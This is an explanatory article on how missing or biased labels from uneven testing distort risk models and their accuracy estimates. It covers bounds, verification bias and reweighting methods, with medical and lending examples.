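# Training and evaluating models when past neglect left labels missing for some groups

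## How a record of what people noticed becomes a training label

Supervised machine learning adjusts a model until its output comes close to the labels recorded for past cases. Each case has features, such as age, symptoms and earlier diagnoses, and a label, such as 1 for a patient who had a disease and 0 for one who did not. Hospitals, courts and banks keep millions of such cases, and developers use them because paying experts to determine the correct label for each one would cost too much. But hospital staff write down what they looked for and found, rather than trying to establish who in the population is ill. A disease that nobody tested for leaves no entry, and in many training sets a missing entry becomes a 0.

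Missed cases would matter less if doctors missed the same share in every group. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, paired Black and White emergency patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. At a Boston teaching hospital, 10.3% of the White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients had a blood culture, a test for infection in the bloodstream. That gap is small, and doctors tested more of the Black patients (19.3%) than the White patients (17.2%) for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. But Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, report that strokes in Florida hospitals go unnoticed about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians test Black patients less.

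### From a symptom to a zero

Suppose a woman in Guangdong, in southern China, has a *Salmonella* infection. If she has mild symptoms or none and stays at home, her case never enters the record. Epidemiologists call this under-ascertainment. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, underreporting means that the patient does see a doctor, but the surveillance system never captures the case.

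*Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* gives figures for each step between illness and a laboratory result. In a household survey, 38.6% of people with diarrhoea had sought medical care. The hospitals that monitor the disease took a specimen from 45.3% of the diarrhoea cases they registered, and tested 29.9% of those specimens. Together, these rates imply that about one in twenty people with diarrhoea gets a laboratory result. This figure covers diarrhoea of any cause, and people with a bad *Salmonella* infection may well go to the doctor more often. The review *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health* gives American estimates of the same order, with about 22% of people with a foodborne illness seeking care and fewer than 5% giving a specimen.

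Public health agencies do not assume the other nineteen are healthy. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, for example, multiplies the number of confirmed cases by a factor for each step at which cases get lost. These multipliers can correct the total, but they cannot identify which people without a laboratory result were infected, so they cannot provide the individual labels that a training set needs.

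Even when a patient's culture grows *Salmonella*, somebody still has to enter a diagnosis code. Software that prepares health records for a model commonly turns each patient into a row of 1s and 0s, one for every code in the International Classification of Diseases. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* that a 0 is ambiguous. A 0 for diabetes may mean that no doctor diagnosed it, that a doctor diagnosed it but never entered the code, or that another clinic entered the code but did not share its files. A patient who has diabetes but was never tested also gets a 0.

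A whole source of data can also be missing for some people. UK Biobank, a British research cohort, combines hospital files, family doctors' files, death and cancer registers and participants' own reports, but not every source covers every participant. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 of these participants to predict future diagnoses. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model's predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part is an artefact of whose hospital files the cohort had. Even with complete files, doctors have more chances to record something new for patients who visit hospital more often. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis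 accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) raises this caution about its own predictions.

Finally, the developer needs a rule for turning database entries into labels, and that rule can be crude. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) worked backwards from the published labels of a collection of chest X-rays and health records, and found a single rule that reproduces them for 10,477 of 10,479 patients. The rule marks a patient positive for a disease if the title of any diagnosis code from the last admission in the file contains a keyword. A diagnosis from an earlier stay is therefore lost unless a doctor coded it again. The rule also produced many false positives. Only 11.1% of the patients labeled positive for tuberculosis had a diagnosis of tuberculosis, rather than a skin-test reaction or a note of past disease.

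### The practice of coding untested people as negative

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let *Y* be the true outcome: 1 if the person has the disease, whether or not anyone recorded it. Let *T* be the testing decision, 1 if somebody tested the person and 0 if not. *X* stands for the features that the model receives, and *A* for the person's social or demographic group. The recorded label, Ỹ, is what the data set contains in place of *Y*. When developers store untested people as negative,

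Ỹ = *Y* × *T*.

A tested person's label equals the truth, and everyone else's is 0. Chang and Wiens (2024) state this rule in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* and list half a dozen clinical studies that follow it. The rule assumes that the test is always right. If the test can err, we can define *T* = 1 to mean that someone tested the person and got the right answer, and the rule still holds for people who have the disease.

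Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, found models for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and infections caught in hospital that were trained with untested patients labelled 0, meaning no disease. The usual defence, they report, is that a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small fraction who get tested, whereas a hospital wants a score for everybody. Doctors also tend to test people who look ill, so for a rare disease most of those 0s will be correct. Larger projects do something similar with diagnosis codes. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), which draws on about five million patients in Taiwan and the United States, the positives are patients with a code for the disease and the negatives come from patients without one.

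The equation has a consequence for anything fitted to such labels. The chance that a person with given features has a *recorded* positive is a product:

P(Ỹ = 1 | *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*) × P(*T* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *X*, *A*).

The probability that the records show a person as positive is the risk the developer wants to know multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of truly positive people whom the records show as positive. A model that fits the records perfectly predicts this product, so if the detection rate differs between groups, the predictions will differ even if the risk is the same. A truly positive case (*Y* = 1) whose label is 0 or absent is a missed positive.

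### Absent labels, false labels and substitute labels

People use "missing labels" loosely for three situations that call for different remedies.

In the first case, some people in the data set have no label because an earlier decision prevented anyone from seeing the outcome, but the developer at least knows which labels are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial if released. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for such data in 2017.

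Missing labels are harder to spot under disparate censorship than under selective labels, because untested people are recorded as 0, just like people who tested negative. Chang and colleagues, who coined the term, apply it to any difference in testing rates between groups and call a difference at equal risk "undertesting". Undertesting does harm when it leaves more missed positives in one group. If the data set still shows who was tested, a developer can delete the 0s of untested people, which leaves their labels missing, as in selective labels. Laboratory orders usually show who was tested, but a table of diagnosis codes often does not, and then untested people can't be distinguished from those who tested negative.

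Proxy outcomes are a different problem. Everyone may have an accurate label, but the label measures something other than the quantity of interest. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as using the cost of care to stand for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a manager's reviews for job performance. The first was the choice behind a well-known American health algorithm that under-recommended Black patients for extra care. Testing everyone would not help, because the records are already complete but measure the wrong thing.

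The three can occur together. Re-arrest is a proxy for offending, it depends on where police patrol, and courts cannot observe it for defendants in jail.

Several fields encountered this problem separately. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have written about it since at least 1978, mostly under the name "verification bias", as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) recount in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Lenders see repayment only on the loans they granted, and credit scorers call their guesses about refused applicants "reject inference". Econometricians treat the problem as sample selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same product of outcome and selection in different notation, and stresses that a judge may act on facts missing from the data set. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later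 and added their own terms.

### Two groups with the same disease

In a simple example, two groups have 1,000 members each, and 200 people in each group are sick. Doctors use a perfect test on 500 randomly chosen people from the first group and 250 from the second. On average, they find 100 cases in the first group and 50 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
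| Truly sick | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Tested | 500 | 250 |
| Recorded cases | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Missed positives | 100 | 150 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |

Suppose we fit a model to these records, with every untested person stored as a 0. If the features include group membership, the best-fitting prediction is 10% for the first group and 5% for the second. The second group's predicted risk is half the first's, though illness is equally common in both. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues warn that deleting the group variable may not help, because postcode or insurance type may act as a proxy for it. Everyone would get the same prediction only if nothing in *X* differed between the groups, and that prediction, 7.5%, would still be far below the true 20%.

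Developers guard against bad models by testing them on data held back from training. This safeguard fails here because a test set drawn at random from the same records also has about 10% positives in the first group and 5% in the second, which matches the model's predictions.

Four measures of accuracy are standard. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a model flags, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that one in ten people given a 10% risk turn out positive. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 7%, which means all of the first group and none of the second.

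| Measure | Against recorded labels | Against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Specificity | 51% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Risk in first group | predicted 10%, recorded 10% | predicted 10%, true 20% |
| Risk in second group | predicted 5%, recorded 5% | predicted 5%, true 20% |

When evaluated against the records, the model is perfectly calibrated and its AUC is 0.09 above chance. That 0.09 comes from predicting who got tested, and the model does no better than chance at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.

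Using the model can keep the error going. Chang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which low scores lead to fewer tests. In the example, if the hospital divides next year's 750 tests in proportion to predicted risk, the first group gets 500 and the second 250, and the new records will look just like the old ones. If it tests people in order of score, highest first, the first group gets all 750 and the second group's recorded disease falls to zero.

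Dropping the untested people solves the problem in this example. It leaves 100 cases in 500 tests for one group and 50 in 250 for the other, a rate of 20% in both. This works because the doctors chose whom to test at random within each group. Real doctors choose by how the patient looks, what the family says and much else that is never entered in the database. As Schubert and colleagues note, the people with labels therefore may not resemble the people on whom a hospital will use the model.

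Undertesting does not always ruin every measure. In the first group, doctors found half the cases of every kind, so a model with useful features such as age or fever would give scores half as high as they should be but still rank patients correctly. Chang and colleagues proved that ranking within a group can also stay correct under some kinds of uneven testing, if the threshold at which clinicians order a test depends on the same combination of features as the disease, so that they miss cases least often among the patients most likely to have it. They describe this condition as restrictive.

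### Why more data does not help, and why random noise is milder

With 1,000 people in the second group, the recorded rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 people and the same testing habits, the margin shrinks to about 0.14 points, but the recorded rate is still around 5% and the true rate is still 20%. A larger sample reduces the error from having too few records, but this gap comes from how people made the records.

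Random label noise is a different case. Suppose a careless clerk flips one label in ten, in either direction and regardless of who the patient is. With complete testing, both groups would then have a recorded rate of 26% (180 of the 200 sick people, plus 80 of the 800 healthy ones). That rate is wrong, but it is the same for both groups, and in general a person at higher risk is still more likely to have a recorded positive. A model trained on enough data would therefore rank people by risk correctly, and an independent second reading of the file would catch many of the clerk's errors. A second reading can't show whether an untested patient was sick, because the hospital's file contains no test result and the 0 accurately reflects that absence.

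Much of the research on label errors still assumes errors much like the clerk's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine learning often treats errors in human annotators' labels as uniform or purely random, although decades of work in other fields suggest that they have structure. Some items are harder to label than others, and some annotators err consistently in one direction. In the two-group example, every error labels a sick person as healthy, and the second group has 50% more errors than the first.

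## What the records alone cannot settle

In the two-group example, we know that 200 people in each group are sick, but a hospital would have only its records. For the second group, the records show 1,000 people, 250 tests and 50 positive results. How many sick people the hospital should infer from this depends on why the other 750 people were not tested. Statisticians sort the possible reasons into three classes, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

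Labels are missing completely at random if testing has nothing to do with the outcome, the features or the group, as when a hospital draws names from a hat. They are missing at random if testing may depend on recorded facts but, among people with the same recorded features and group, does not depend on the true outcome:

P(*T* = 1 | *Y*, *X*, *A*) = P(*T* = 1 | *X*, *A*).

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because testing can be far from random overall. A hospital that tests everyone over 65 and a random tenth of younger patients meets the condition if its records include each patient's age. The two-group example also met it, since doctors chose by chance within each group. Finally, labels are missing not at random if testing still depends on the true outcome among people whose records look the same. This happens when a doctor orders a test because the patient is sweating but nobody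 records the sweating.

If labels are missing at random, it follows that untested people have the same risk as tested people with the same features:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*, *T* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*, *T* = 1).

This assumption lets us use the outcomes of tested people to estimate those of untested people. But the left-hand side is about people whose outcomes nobody saw, so no analysis of the records can check the assumption. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls it non-refutable. A hospital can sometimes rule out the stricter condition, for example by noticing that tested patients are older than untested ones. It can't check in the same way whether the outcome itself affected who was tested.

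Three different hospitals could have produced the second group's records:

| | Doctors tested at random | Doctors found every case | Doctors overlooked the sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick among the 250 tested | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sick among the 750 untested | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| True prevalence | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Detection rate | 25% | 100% | 14% |
| Share of healthy people tested | 25% | 21% | 31% |
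| Recorded rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A recorded rate of 5% could come from a group with little disease and excellent detection or from one with a lot of disease and poor detection. A model trained on the records would be the same in all three hospitals. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Without an assumption about the untested people, the prevalence of the disease is not identified.

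### The widest range the records allow

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 that researchers in this position should work out which answers the data leave open. His example, as Molinari recounts it, was the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later, when interviewers can find only some of the people they first spoke to. The derivation starts by splitting the population into tested and untested people:

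P(*Y* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 1) P(*T* = 1) + P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0) P(*T* = 0).

We can calculate every term on the right-hand side from the records except P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0), the risk among untested people. That risk must lie between 0 and 1, so setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible prevalence and setting it to 1 gives the highest.

In the first group, doctors found 100 cases and left 500 people untested. If none of the 500 is sick, the prevalence is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If all of them are, it is 600 in 1,000, or 60%. In the second group, with 50 known cases and 750 untested people, the prevalence lies between 5% and 80%. These limits are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the untested people.

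The width of each range equals the group's untested share, which is 50 percentage points for the first group and 75 for the second. The number of cases found among tested people moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. So the group that doctors test less always has the wider range, however healthy or sick it is.

The records also can't settle which group is sicker. The second group's disease rate could be 70 percentage points higher than the first's (80% against 10%) or 55 points lower (5% against 60%). The records would prove the first group sicker only if the second group's upper bound fell below 10%. Doctors have already found disease in 5% of the second group, so that would require leaving fewer than 5% of its members untested.

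If the data set doesn't show who was tested, any 0 could be a missed positive, so both upper bounds rise to 100%. Recording each test therefore narrows the first group's range by 40 percentage points and the second's by 20.

### Limiting how far untested people may differ

Few people would believe that all 750 untested people are sick. A sensitivity assumption limits how much untested people may differ from similar tested people, without claiming that they are the same. In both groups, 20% of tested people were sick, so each assumption in the table below implies a possible risk for untested people.

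| Assumption about untested people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 60% | 5% to 80% |
| Between half and double the risk of tested people | 15% to 30% | 12.5% to 35% |
| No sicker than tested people | 10% to 20% | 5% to 20% |
| Same risk as tested people (missing at random) | 20% | 20% |
| None of them is sick (stored as 0) | 10% | 5% |

The last row shows the usual practice of coding untested people as negative. This is as extreme as assuming that every untested person is sick, although it looks like a way to avoid making assumptions. Only the last two rows give a single number for each group, and one shows a difference between the groups while the other shows none. Under the three weaker assumptions, either group could be the sicker one.

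The assumption that untested people are no sicker than tested people is plausible when doctors mostly test those who look ill, but less so for a neglected group. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, found it highly credible in the spring of 2020, when patients generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, notes that the assumption may need relaxing if getting tested carries a stigma or if those who allocate tests target the wrong patients. If doctors dismiss a group's symptoms, its untested members could well be sicker than its tested ones.

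### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

*Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) calls the assumption-free range for COVID-19 cases "essentially uninformative". Manski and Molinari report that by 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested. The worst-case ranges for the infection rate were therefore more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

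Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions narrowed the range to 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy. Stoye objected to the second assumption because, if up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, no data can bring the upper bound below 40%, even if every test is negative. He assumed instead that the test detects between 70% and 95% of the infected people who take it, citing the medical literature for this range. For the same day, his upper bounds were 27.9% in Illinois and 26.3% in Italy.

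These ranges are still wide, but they were narrow enough to answer whether COVID-19 was about as deadly as flu, which mattered at the time. An upper bound on infections gives a lower bound on the share of infected people who die. By 24 April, Stoye's bounds implied that at least 0.26% of infected people in Italy had died, well above the roughly 0.1% that people associated with flu. Under Manski and Molinari's assumptions, the lower bound was 0.10%, too low to rule out that COVID-19 was about as deadly as flu.

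The dispute about flu was therefore over an assumption about false negatives, and readers could see this because both papers reported ranges. This is the main reply to the complaint that the ranges are too wide. Molinari describes the aim of such work as showing how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. If the hospital in the example reports a prevalence of 20% for both groups, it is also making an assumption, but readers who see only that figure can't tell.

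A narrower range is not always better, though. Stoye also tried assuming that infected people had higher odds of getting a test than uninfected people. For Italy on 24 April, the upper bound is 16.9% with no minimum set for how much higher, 9.4% if the odds were at least double, and 5.1% if they were at least five times as high. Stoye warns that these tighter bounds are less credible, and the test counts can't be used to choose between them.

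### Loan applicants whom the bank never funded

The same reasoning applies to a model's predictions and its accuracy. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, study cases where the people who made past decisions may have acted on unrecorded information that also bears on the outcome. They work with the difference in risk between unselected and selected people who have the same features:

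δ(*X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 0) − P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 1).

The true risk for people with features *X* is the risk among those selected plus δ(*X*) times the share not selected, where δ(*X*) is how much higher the risk is among unselected people than among selected people. Setting δ(*X*) to zero assumes that labels are missing at random, and leaving it unrestricted gives Manski's worst-case bounds. Between these extremes, a researcher can limit δ(*X*) to some multiple of the observed risk. A researcher can also limit it using a second outcome that is known for everybody, such as default on a credit card, if that outcome agrees with the missing one equally often among selected and unselected people. Any such limit gives a range for the model's error, sensitivity or AUC.

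Their data were 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third ended in a funded loan, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months.

Rambachan and colleagues compared a default-risk score trained on funded loans with a cautious one that allows for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones. If the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from one score to the other would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

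They also checked whether the ordinary score works less well for poorer applicants. If labels are missing at random, its mean squared error is 24.2% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded applicants. Under the same missing-at-random assumption, AUC was almost equal for the two groups, at 0.616 below the median and 0.603 above it. Allowing unfunded applicants to be up to 1.25 times as risky gave AUC ranges that nearly coincide, 0.581 to 0.654 below the median and 0.567 to 0.653 above it.

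So the conclusion about income groups depended more on the measure of accuracy than on the unfunded applicants. When defaults are rare, squared error tends to be larger in a group with more defaults, even if the score ranks its members just as well, and this may explain the disagreement. The threshold of 1.69 gives a lender a specific number to debate, but it also assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than similar funded ones. Some unfunded applicants turn down the bank's offer because a competitor has offered them credit, and they may be safer.

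### Proving that a better algorithm exists

American employment law can make a selection procedure unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. It is hard to tell whether such an alternative exists when many outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* approaches this question using a frontier defined by three measures: the error in each of two groups and the disparity between them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm using the same features does better on one measure without doing worse on another.

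When it makes no assumption about who gets tested, the paper covers yes-or-no outcomes. It measures error as the share of decisions that are wrong, and disparity as the difference between groups in the share that the algorithm flags. Disparity is known exactly because it doesn't depend on anyone's outcome. The error rates can only be bounded, and so can the frontier, because each way of filling in the missing labels produces a different frontier.

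Even so, it is sometimes possible to prove that an algorithm is worse than it needs to be. The method is to fill in every missing label with the algorithm's own decision, which makes the algorithm look as good as possible. Suppose two groups each contain 100 patients with the same features, and the algorithm flags none of them. In each group, doctors tested 70 patients and found 60 sick. If all 30 untested patients are healthy, flagging nobody makes 60 mistakes per group and flagging everybody makes 40. If some of the 30 are sick, the advantage of flagging everybody is even larger. Flagging everybody therefore improves accuracy in both groups whatever the missing labels are, and leaves the disparity unchanged. The paper proves a general version: if no way of filling in the labels puts the current algorithm on the frontier, then a single alternative lowers both groups' error however the labels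 are filled in, without increasing disparity.

Such proof is rarely available for neglected groups. In the example, the change is certain to help only because recorded positives make up more than half of all patients with those features. Recorded positives can't exceed half where doctors test only a quarter of the patients, as in the second group of the earlier example. The theorem also requires some recorded positives and some recorded negatives for every combination of features, so it doesn't cover a kind of patient whom nobody tests.

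Much more can be learned from the records if labels are missing at random and there is overlap, which means that every kind of person has some chance of being tested. The paper shows that the whole frontier can then be identified, for any measure of error, by reweighting the tested cases. Its main version of the assumption also requires that people with the same features have the same chance of being tested whatever their group, which disparate censorship can violate. A weaker version allows testing rates to differ between groups, as long as there is overlap within each one. Both versions hold if an institution selects people by a lottery whose odds depend only on recorded features. They may fail if officials use interviews, free-text notes or history that never reached the database. The paper's results are theoretical, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

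### What a proxy can show about the real outcome

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines what a fairness check against a proxy outcome implies about the true outcome. It focuses on sufficiency, which requires that, among people with the same score, the outcome be equally common in every group.

They draw causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Illness leads to medical spending, for instance, so spending is downstream of illness. They call a downstream proxy unbiased if it doesn't vary with group among people with the same true outcome. A recorded diagnosis is therefore biased whenever detection rates differ between groups. Suppose the rates are 50% and 25%, as in the two-group example, and a model with more features gives a patient from each group a score of 10%, which matches the records. Dividing by the detection rates gives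 true risks of 20% and 40%.

If a downstream proxy is unbiased, a model that fails the check against the proxy must also fail it against the true outcome. Passing proves less, because a noisy proxy can make a real difference look smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Mhasawade and colleagues found that a violation looked smaller when they measured it with the noisier of two unbiased proxies. If an unbiased proxy is instead upstream, meaning that it is a cause of the true outcome, only a pass is certain to hold for the true outcome too. A model can pass against a biased proxy and fail against the true outcome, as the models trained on biased proxies did in the simulations.

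Mhasawade and colleagues then used synthetic data imitating the records behind the American health algorithm that used cost to stand for medical need. They treated spending as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When the model did not use race as an input, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race closed the spending gap at the score where the program begins to consider patients for extra care, which a developer who checked only spending would have counted as an improvement. But the gap in chronic conditions widened, probably because the model could now learn that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness and so gave them lower scores.

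The method needs at least one proxy that is known to be unbiased, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to recognise a biased proxy without one. Their own proxy, a count of chronic conditions, may be biased because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more of these conditions in Black patients, the real difference in illness is larger than they measured.

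## Estimating a model's accuracy from the cases that were checked

If labels are missing at random, a hospital can estimate a model's accuracy as a single figure instead of a range. But scoring the model only on tested patients usually gives the wrong figure, because doctors test some kinds of patients more than others.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a cancer that 100 of them have. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so it flags 80 of the sick people and 180 of the healthy ones. Doctors then biopsy a random 90% of the flagged people and a random 10% of the unflagged people.

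| | Everyone | Checked | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 80 | 72 | 1.11 | 80 |
| Sick, unflagged | 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 180 | 162 | 1.11 | 180 |
| Healthy, unflagged | 720 | 72 | 10 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% | | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 31% | | 80% |

Doctors find only two of the 20 cancers that the model missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. They also check few of the healthy people the model correctly did not flag, so its specificity appears to be 31%.

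Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, called verification bias, in 1978, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Researchers often overlooked it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias, and another of 112 studies in major journals, 54% of which had the bias.

The fewer unflagged people doctors check, the higher a model's sensitivity appears. If doctors checked 30% of the unflagged people, the apparent sensitivity would be 92%; if they checked 1%, it would be 99.7%. So a hospital that rarely follows up one group's unflagged patients will tend to conclude that the model misses almost no cases in that group.

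### Letting each checked person stand for several others

The last two columns of the table show inverse-probability weighting. The hospital first estimates each person's chance of a check from the recorded features:

*e*(*X*) = P(*T* = 1 | *X*).

Here *X* includes the model's output and, where testing differs between groups, the group. Each checked person gets a weight of 1/*e*(*X*), and the hospital calculates sensitivity and specificity from the weighted counts. Doctors checked one in ten unflagged people, so each one they checked counts as ten. The two cancers they found among these people count as 20, and both measures return to 80%.

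We made up the chances in this example, but a hospital has to estimate them, usually with a second model that predicts who gets a biopsy. Any error in that model carries over into the weights.

Begg and Greenes reached the same answer with a different calculation. Of the flagged people doctors checked, 31% are sick. Doctors chose at random which flagged people to check, so the same share of those they didn't check should be sick. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this works only if the decision to check depends on the test result alone. If doctors also considered, say, whether a patient had a family history of the disease, the hospital would have to do the calculation separately for patients with and without one.

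### Predicting the outcomes that nobody saw

This second route is a simple case of outcome modelling. The hospital fits a model to the checked people that predicts the true outcome from their features:

*m*(*X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 1).

It then applies the predictions to everyone. Doctors found cancer in two of the 74 unflagged people they checked, or 2.7%, so the estimate for all 740 unflagged people is 20 cancers. The estimated sensitivity is the total predicted risk of the flagged people divided by the total predicted risk of everyone.

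Weighting fails if *e*(*X*) is wrong and outcome modelling fails if *m*(*X*) is wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines them, using this quantity for each person in place of the true outcome:

*m*(*X*) + (*T* / *e*(*X*)) × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)).

The estimate starts from the predicted risk. For each checked person, it then adds the prediction's error, weighted to represent similar people whom nobody checked.

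Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every unflagged person a 10% risk, which implies 74 missed cancers. Among the 74 people whom doctors checked, the model predicts 7.4 cancers, but doctors found two, an excess of 5.4. Multiplying that excess by the weight of ten gives 54, and subtracting 54 from the 74 predicted cancers gives a corrected estimate of 20. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, the prediction errors cancel out, so the correction is zero. The next table shows the estimated number of missed cancers in each case, with a wrong weight of five instead of ten.

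| | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome model wrong | 74 | 20 | 20 |
| Weights wrong | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 74 | 10 | 47 |

When both are wrong, the combined estimate can be worse than one of its parts. Here it is off by 27, while weighting alone is off by 10. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) looks for safer estimates in this situation.

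None of these methods works if labels are not missing at random. Suppose doctors biopsy unflagged people who look ill, nobody records how they look, and 8 of the 74 biopsies find cancer instead of 2. Weighting turns the 8 into 80 missed cancers, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 50%. Outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimate give the same wrong answer, because both models fit the records perfectly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this objection for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors' treatment decisions determine whose recovery is observed, and those decisions may depend on unrecorded bedside signs. In such cases the hospital can only give ranges, like those for the Australian loans. The error can be severe. Schubert and colleagues found heart-attack models that did well among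 tested patients and worse than chance among untested ones.

### Groups that doctors almost never check

The other condition, overlap, fails if doctors never check a group's unflagged members. Their chance of being checked is then zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero, and there are no checked cases to apply it to.

Checking very few unflagged people is nearly as bad as checking none. Suppose a second group also has 1,000 members and 100 cancers, and the model again finds 80 of them, but doctors check only one in 200 of the unflagged members. That is about four people, each standing for 200. Nine times in ten, the checks find none of the 20 missed cancers, and the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it counts as 200 missed cancers, and the corrected sensitivity is 29%. The weighted count of missed cancers is right on average over many repetitions, but no single hospital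 would get a sensitivity close to the true 80%.

An outcome model would still produce a plausible estimate for this group, using data from patients with similar features in the first group. The estimate assumes that similar features mean similar risk in both groups, which nobody can verify without testing more of the second group.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, measured how much corrected accuracy estimates can vary. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.750, in which doctors checked 10% of people, mostly those with high scores. Across 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860, about as wide as the margin of error for a fully checked study of 100 patients. In another version, doctors checked 60% of people but almost none of the lowest-scoring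 third, and the estimates still ran from 0.552 to 0.819. The correction's reliability therefore depends on how many low-scoring people doctors check, which can be very few even when the overall checking rate is high.

Published results can also depend on a single patient. A 2004 study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. According to Cronin and Vickers, it would have been 70% if one woman with a negative swab had turned out to have the disease.

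Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing whom to check. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose reviewing the charts of all flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. Because researchers set the chance of a check, they don't have to estimate it, and both conditions hold by design. Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with an algorithm for detecting breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, reviewing the charts of 125 to 175 unflagged patients for each endpoint. Their formula can also be used to calculate how much extra checks improve precision. For the 20 missed cancers in the opening example, the standard error is about 13 with 74 random checks and about 8 with 175.

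The method assumes that a chart review always reveals the true outcome. This is reasonable when the chart records a recurrence that an algorithm overlooked. But if nobody tested for a disease, the chart may contain no trace of it, in which case the hospital would need to test the sampled patients.

### Child-abuse calls and personal loans

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues applied the doubly robust approach to evaluating risk scores in public services. Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate a family. A score trained on what happened to past families will underestimate the danger to those whom an investigation helped. The researchers argued that a call worker needs to know the risk if nobody investigates. For families the county did investigate, the outcome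 without an investigation is missing, just as a biopsy result is missing for a patient who never had a biopsy.

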